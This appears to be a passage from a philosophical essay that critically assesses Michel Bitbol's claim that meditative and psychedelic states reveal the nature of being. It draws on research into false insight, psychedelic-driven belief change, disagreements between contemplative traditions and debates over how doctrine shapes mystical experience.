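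Psychologists have tested whether a feeling of sudden understanding can make an unrelated claim seem true. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) showed people statements such as "Free will is a powerful ____", with the last word given as an anagram ("oinliusl", for "illusion"). People had 15 seconds to solve the anagram. They then rated how true the statement was, from 1 to 12, and said whether they had felt an "aha" moment while solving it.

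Unscrambling "illusion" provides no evidence about free will, but statements that came with an aha moment scored 7.21 on average, against 6.35 for the others. A second sample gave nearly the same result (7.34 against 6.52). The effect was small in both samples (d, the difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was about 0.24). In a later experiment, aha moments made no reliable difference for people who waited ten seconds between the anagram and the statement (d = 0.03).

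The experimenters couldn't assign aha moments at random, and people reported them only after rating the statement. Some may have found a statement convincing and then remembered solving the anagram as more of a discovery. People who had the ten-second delay answered the questions in the same order but showed no effect, which is some evidence against this.

Bitbol could fairly say that this has little to do with mysticism. The anagrams shifted people's judgments by less than one point out of twelve, and the effect was gone in ten seconds, while mystical convictions can last for decades. Puzzle solutions that come with an aha feeling are also right more often than other solutions. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* reports experiments in which people read words on a theme and then solved anagrams that looked like another word on that theme but weren't. Many people had false aha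 moments, but these felt weaker than true ones, so perhaps an overwhelming conviction deserves more trust than a faint one.

A feeling of insight is probably a good guide when someone can check the answer. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) reanalysed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their best idea each day for two weeks and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later they rated the same ideas again. The physicists' ratings of their aha ideas had risen from 3.98 to 4.45, while the writers' had fallen from 5.07 to 4.59. The writers still rated their aha ideas slightly above their other ones, so the feeling had some value, but it had led them to expect too much. Physicists usually work on problems where a calculation can show that they are wrong. Someone who concludes that awareness is the nature of being has no such test,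 and lacks even the check that writers get from publishers, who can reject an idea.

Drugs may make the problem worse. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* (Timmermann, Watts and Dupuis, 2022) describes a man who took 25 mg of psilocybin in a depression trial and felt that he was a baby whose parent was smothering him with a pillow. He said it "felt more real than the here and now". Two months later his depression had lifted and the scene hardly troubled him. By six months the depression had returned, and he was preoccupied with whether somebody had really tried to kill him. Ten more sessions with a therapist helped him ask what the scene meant instead, but nobody found out whether it had happened.

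*Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* describes research suggesting that these drugs can distort the sense of familiarity, so that people later "recognise" things they never encountered, and notes that some people on psychedelics have recalled their own births and even past lives. The case for false insight under psychedelics still rests mostly on theory, memory research and individual patients. But the man's story shows how a feeling that lasted minutes can leave a belief that lasts for months, so the short duration of Laukkonen's effect is less reassuring than it seems.

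### What people come to believe

If altered states revealed the nature of being, we might expect people to come back with similar views about it. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) surveyed people before and after a psychedelic ceremony, asking, for instance, whether another realm exists beyond the physical world, whether all things have some kind of mind, and whether the mind is just the brain at work. Among the 122 people in the main comparison, views had moved away from physicalism after four weeks (d = 0.33) and further after six months (d = 0.46). The 53 people taking a psychedelic for the first time changed more (d = 0.53 and 0.73).

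The survey had no comparison group, so the researchers put the same questions to patients in a depression trial. Thirty received psilocybin and 29 received escitalopram, a common antidepressant. Over six weeks, the psilocybin group moved away from physicalism by 0.45. The escitalopram group moved by 0.2, a shift that could easily be chance. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), on a test that counted only differences in the expected direction. Patients could also usually tell which drug they had taken, and psychedelics have a spiritual reputation, so expectations may have influenced their answers.

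Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, found hardly any movement on the same sort of question. They recruited people who were already planning to take psilocybin, using adverts that didn't mention beliefs. The answers run from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Before | 2–3 months after |
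|---|---|---|
| Only the physical is real, and the mind is the brain at work | −1.07 | −1.05 |
| Only mind is real, and material things derive from it | −0.39 | −0.44 |
| Mind and the physical are completely distinct | −0.56 | −0.67 |
| Some insects can have conscious experience | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plants can have conscious experience | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| The universe is conscious | 1.40 | 1.60 |

The first three answers and the balance of believers, agnostics and atheists barely changed. People did become more inclined to attribute minds to other things, even rocks. An earlier survey by some of the same researchers had found that the share of non-believers fell from 36% to 13%, but it asked people to recall their earlier beliefs, and it was advertised as a study of belief change, which probably attracted people whose beliefs had changed. The newer study had no control group either, and only 657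 of the 7,989 people who answered its first questionnaire completed the study.

Group influence might explain some of the disagreement. In the ceremony survey, people who felt more emotionally in step with the rest of the group changed their beliefs more, and the strength of this link depended on how readily they conformed to their peers. This is what one would expect if the group had supplied the belief and the drug had made it feel like a discovery, though beliefs people get from each other can still be true.

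Even a large and reliable shift in belief would not help Bitbol's case. Several statements on the ceremony questionnaire describe the separate, supernatural realms he rejects. If he counted conviction as evidence for his own view, he would have to count it as evidence for those realms too.

### Revelations that disagree

Meditators also reach different conclusions, and their best-known disagreement is about the self. *Illuminating consciousness* (Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the Upanishads, the witnessing self that remains when a person sets aside body and sensation is identical with *brahman*, the single infinite reality. Advaita Vedanta philosophers built their system on this identity. Most Buddhist schools deny that any such self exists and hold that awareness is a succession of events that depend on conditions and belong to nobody. Both traditions have had expert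 meditators for many centuries, and they can't both be right about the self.

A participant in the DMT research that Timmermann, Watts and Dupuis discuss encountered a green, gooey alien substance and reported that "Everything is silicon based." This report came with the same sort of authority as the others, so it shouldn't be left out for seeming silly.

Bitbol has a good answer to the alien case, because an experience of green goo is full of objects. He needs a different answer to the older dispute over an absolute self, and he can say that both sides agree about what matters. He credits Advaita Vedanta and Kashmir Shaivism with tracing two mistakes back to ordinary experience: believing in permanent, independent objects and identifying oneself with a body or substance. A Buddhist could accept nearly all of that. The dispute would then come from what philosophers added afterwards.

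The philosopher Walter Stace defended a broader version of this idea. He compared mystics from many periods and cultures and found a common core, including a sense of unity, of being outside space and time, and of having met something sacred. Jylkkä points out that the standard questionnaire on mystical experience is based on Stace's list. High scores in different countries are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because respondents are rating features that Stace chose because they were common.

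Retreating to a common core also weakens Bitbol's own claim, because if "an absolute self" is an addition, "the nature of being" looks like one too. Even Buddhist practitioners who talk about the nature of mind disagree about what it includes. Thompson mentions a long-running dispute over whether compassion is already part of it or has to be cultivated. It is odd that experts still disagree about this if the nature of mind simply shows itself to anyone who stops thinking. And when Bitbol sides with the Buddhists against an absolute consciousness, he must be relying on an argument, because the Advaitin has had the experience too.

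### Did the doctrine come first?

The philosopher Steven Katz argued in 1978 that what people have learned shapes all their experiences, including mystical ones. On his view, Hindu, Jewish and Christian mystics have different experiences because of their training, rather than one experience that they describe in different terms. Jewish mystics, for example, usually describe clinging to God while remaining distinct from him, as one would expect from people who have learned that God and the soul are separate.

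A modern case comes from Takiwasi, a centre in the Peruvian Amazon where visitors on two-week retreats take ayahuasca, a brew containing DMT. Dupuis did fieldwork there between 2008 and 2013. The centre teaches a mixture of shamanism, psychotherapy and folk Catholicism, according to which demons cause much of people's suffering. Visitors are often confused by their first visions. In discussions afterwards, staff and other visitors suggest that a demon may have been present, and in later sessions people see demons. One visitor watched the archangel Michael run a demon through with his sword, "as in the religious images". Some visitors turn or return to the Catholic Church for protection.

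Robert Forman replied to Katz in 1990, arguing that awareness without content is possible. Once, when he was meditating alone, a knock at the door made him realise that he had been awake for some time but aware of nothing in particular. Forman accepted that doctrine shapes visions, but argued that it can't shape an experience without content, because a Jewish meditator's empty experience and a Hindu's would have no features by which to differ. On his account, meditators temporarily forget their concepts, including the ones their teachers gave them.

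Katz shows that training often shapes mystical experience, but he mostly assumes that it always does. Some of the 5-MeO-DMT users who lost all sense of space, time and self had no obvious doctrine of emptiness to reproduce. Doctrine might still lead people to seek and prolong such states, and influence how they interpret them afterwards.

Forman's defence also creates a difficulty for Bitbol. If the state is too empty to contain the idea of God, it is also too empty to contain the idea of being, so Forman could not have recognised during it that he had found the nature of anything. He learned what had happened after he heard the knock, when he could use concepts again.

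Bitbol gets his idea of what the state discloses partly from Dzogchen, and Thompson accused him and Vörös of treating Buddhist philosophy as a direct product of meditation, a view scholars call "Buddhist modernism". Historians such as Robert Sharf have argued that many Buddhist texts on the stages of meditation are prescriptive works of scholarship rather than records of their authors' experiences. Buddhist philosophers also argued with rivals, commented on scripture and defended what their school already taught. So when a Dzogchen practitioner describes the nature of mind, an unknown part of the description comes from that history. Bitbol could still defend the doctrine by argument, but he can't treat it as a second, independent observation that confirms the first.

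### Where does interpretation begin?

The strongest objection to Bitbol's claim comes from his own rule that only the interpretation of an experience can be an illusion. The rule covers spontaneous interpretations, which people make without noticing. So the woman could be wrong that she was "in touch with the nature of being", even if this seemed to her to be part of the experience.

He might reply that she isn't interpreting anything, because in an endo-ontology being is simply what appears. On this view, she knows being by experiencing it, as one knows the taste of coffee by tasting it, and an experience isn't a statement that could be false.

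This is a serious reply, and there probably is knowledge of that kind. But someone who drinks coffee for the first time might believe it is a strange sort of tea. She knows exactly how it tastes, but she can't tell from the taste what she is drinking. Similarly, the woman may know what contentless awareness is like better than any neuroscientist does, and still not know whether it is the nature of being, the nature of her mind, or what a brain does when it stays awake with nothing to model. She has to decide between these on other grounds.

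Bitbol could insist that the word "being" is only a name for whatever appears. That would protect him from error, but it would also weaken his claim so much that a physicalist could easily accept it.

### Less construction, or just less?

Bitbol calls the ordinary waking state "overfabricated", which suggests that a less fabricated state would be truer, but it isn't obvious why it would be. After damage to certain visual areas, some people see only in shades of grey. Their brains construct less than other people's do, but nobody thinks they see objects more accurately as a result.

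Bitbol's best answer is the lucid dream. A dreamer who realises that she is dreaming stops believing that the street she is walking down is real, and this brings her closer to the truth. The natural attitude, our waking belief in independently existing objects, might be a similar mistake. But the dreamer's belief was false because she was actually in bed, whereas Bitbol and the realist disagree about whether the waking belief is false at all. If independent objects do exist, someone who stops believing in them in an altered state has lost knowledge.

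Elsewhere in the same review, Bitbol agrees with Thompson that the ego is "a construction but not an illusion", and he says the same about the sense of having a body. That is surely sensible, since people also construct maps and thermometers and use them to find things out. But if a construction can be sound, the fact that ordinary experience is constructed doesn't show that it hides the truth.

Arora (2025), in *The spiritual core of the hard problem*, gives a reason to expect that people perceive more of the truth when the brain processes less. According to the "filter theory", which goes back to James and Henri Bergson, the brain doesn't produce consciousness but limits a wider consciousness to what is useful for survival, as a radio picks out one station. Arora argues that when the filter relaxes, people experience more of what was always there, and cites findings that psychedelics reduce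 activity in part of the brain while experience becomes richer.

The filter theory would give Bitbol the support he needs, but the evidence for it is weak. Reduced activity in one network doesn't mean reduced activity across the whole brain, and the EEG signal became more complex under DMT, which fits the view that brains produce experience. Filter theorists and physicalists both expect drugs, anaesthetics and injuries to change experience. To distinguish the two theories, someone would have to receive information that their brain couldn't have supplied, and hidden-image tests in hospitals haven't shown this. Bitbol would probably reject the filter theory anyway, since a wider consciousness broadcasting to brains sounds a lot like the transcendent realm he says he isn't talking about.

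People can still learn from a poorer state. Bitbol says that out-of-body experiences disclose the "fabric" of embodiment, because they show that the sense of owning a body and the sense of being located in it are separable. The word "disclose" is apt here, since a mechanic can likewise learn which parts an engine needs by removing some and seeing whether it still runs. If awareness really can continue without a sense of self, then a sense of self isn't necessary for awareness. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that awareness without a sense of self is the true form of awareness.

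### Who is allowed to judge?

Bitbol thinks that researchers must change themselves to understand consciousness, so he may feel that people who have never been in an altered state aren't entitled to an opinion. This view has some merit. Few people would trust a tone-deaf critic's judgment of Schubert, and learning to judge a proof in algebraic geometry takes years.

Trained mathematicians, though, mostly agree about which proofs work, while contemplatives disagree about what their experiences show. Some of the doubters have had the training. The psychologist Susan Blackmore had a dramatic out-of-body experience as a student in 1970 and later practised Zen for decades, and came to believe that nothing had left her body. Metzinger, who traces pure awareness to a model in the brain, is a long-term meditator. If Bitbol says that such people haven't been transformed enough, he needs a test of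 transformation that doesn't depend on whether they agree with him.

Bitbol explains why so few Westerners want this sort of awakening by borrowing Descartes's remark that we "dread being woken up" from a pleasant illusion. That may be so, but a sceptic can equally say that people believe in an ever-present awareness because they dread dying. Either explanation might be true of some people, but neither bears on whether the belief is correct.

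The claim is, and should be, open to more ordinary criticism. Anyone can ask, without going on a retreat, whether it is consistent, whether it follows from what the woman reports, and whether she would have reported the same thing if the claim were false.

### Do the objections beg the question?

Bitbol might reply that these critics all ask whether the experience matches something, as if being were an object separate from it. He rejects that standard. He could add that the critics would never treat ordinary perception this way. Seeing a kettle is also a brain process, and nobody doubts the kettle for that reason. *Reconciling Mystical Experiences with Naturalistic Psychedelic Science* makes a similar point about theories. Materialism is a brain process in materialists' heads, yet they believe it describes the world.

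Bitbol is right that finding a neural cause for an experience is not enough to debunk it. If it were, every experience would be debunked, including those of the person reading the brain scan. Anyone who says that mystical states are "just" brain chemistry therefore needs a further argument.

When someone sees a kettle, the kettle is part of what causes the experience. If it were removed, they would stop seeing it, other things being equal, which is why we can learn about kettles by seeing them. Jylkkä asks what could play that causal role in a mystical experience, when the person has turned away from the world, and calls this the hard problem of mysticism. If physicalism were true, a meditator whose brain had stopped representing objects and a self would presumably feel exactly as she does now. The experience is equally likely on both views, so by the likelihood ratio it favours neither.

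Bitbol can object that even this treats the experience as evidence about something else, when on his view nothing separates the experience from what it reveals. Jylkkä agrees with him about one part of reality, our own consciousness. On Jylkkä's account, we know it by *being* it, not merely by representing it, and psychedelics may make people more aware of what it is in itself. But Jylkkä sees no way to get from this to knowledge of reality at large. Even the claim about consciousness needs some care, since people are wrong about how much of their visual experience is clear, although they *are* that experience.

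The charge of begging the question is fair against some critics. Someone who rejects the claim because science has found no such thing as "being" has missed Bitbol's point. But the charge doesn't answer the other objections. Asking that two traditions not contradict each other isn't an object-centred demand, and neither is asking Bitbol why he thinks this mode of being is "permanently present".

### What someone can learn

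The philosopher Chris Letheby takes a much more modest view of psychedelics in *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021). He starts from a worry that Caporuscio (2022), in *Belief Now, True Belief Later*, calls the comforting delusion objection. If these drugs help patients only by persuading them that a divine consciousness holds the universe together, and no such consciousness exists, then doctors are treating depression with a pleasant falsehood. Letheby, a naturalist, thinks the cosmic beliefs are probably false. He replies that the benefit comes mainly from loosening people's fixed ideas about themselves.

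On his account, people can also learn things from these experiences that a naturalist should accept. Someone whose sense of self dissolves for an hour learns first-hand that it can dissolve, and that what had seemed the unchanging owner of her thoughts is something her mind was doing. She may also discover new ways of attending to a painful memory, or feel more vividly something she had always known, such as that she will die. The case of the man with the pillow shows that none of this is guaranteed.

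One result from the ceremony survey, which Letheby co-authored, fits poorly with his reply. People whose beliefs moved further from physicalism also gained more in well-being. Those beliefs may have comforted them and so produced some of the gain. But a powerful experience could equally have caused both changes, or people who felt better might have become more receptive to the worldview that came with the experience.

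Caporuscio adds that beliefs about oneself have an advantage over beliefs about the cosmos, such as the belief that the universe is conscious, because holding them can help make them true. A patient who leaves a session convinced that she can live without alcohol may be wrong that evening and right a year later, partly because she believed it.

Bitbol could accept everything Letheby says people learn, but he also wants conclusions about what exists. The most promising support for him comes from philosophers who don't mention altered states. In *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, DeBrota and List (2026) defend the idea that some facts are irreducibly first-personal. When List looks at a beige computer screen, it is a fact for everybody that Christian List sees a beige screen, but the fact he would express as "I see a beige screen" is a fact only from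 his perspective. They argue that a complete impersonal description of the world would leave this second fact out.

If there are first-personal facts, a familiar picture of reality has to change. Suppose "I see a beige screen" is a fact for List and "I don't see a beige screen" is a fact for DeBrota. These can't both simply hold in one coherent world. Either facts hold relative to subjects, or reality isn't a coherent whole, or there are many subjective worlds. DeBrota and List don't claim to have shown which is right, and a philosopher can avoid the choice by denying that first-personal facts are more than a way of speaking.

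This is surprisingly close to the endo-ontology that Bitbol took from Merleau-Ponty. Bitbol might even use first-personal facts to reconcile the Advaitin with the Buddhist, by saying that each correctly describes being from within. But the Advaitin would reject this, because the self she claims to have found is supposed to be everyone's. And if first-personal facts hold only from one person's standpoint, a meditator who discovers one has learned something about reality, but only about her own part of it.

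Bitbol can still hold that an impersonal account of the world may leave something out, and that altered states can make people take this possibility seriously when an argument wouldn't. Someone who has spent ten minutes without a sense of self may well find it easier to doubt that the world consists only of objects. But altered states provide no special evidence for this view. If DeBrota and List are right, a person can find a fact that no impersonal description contains in an ordinary experience, such as looking at a beige computer screen.
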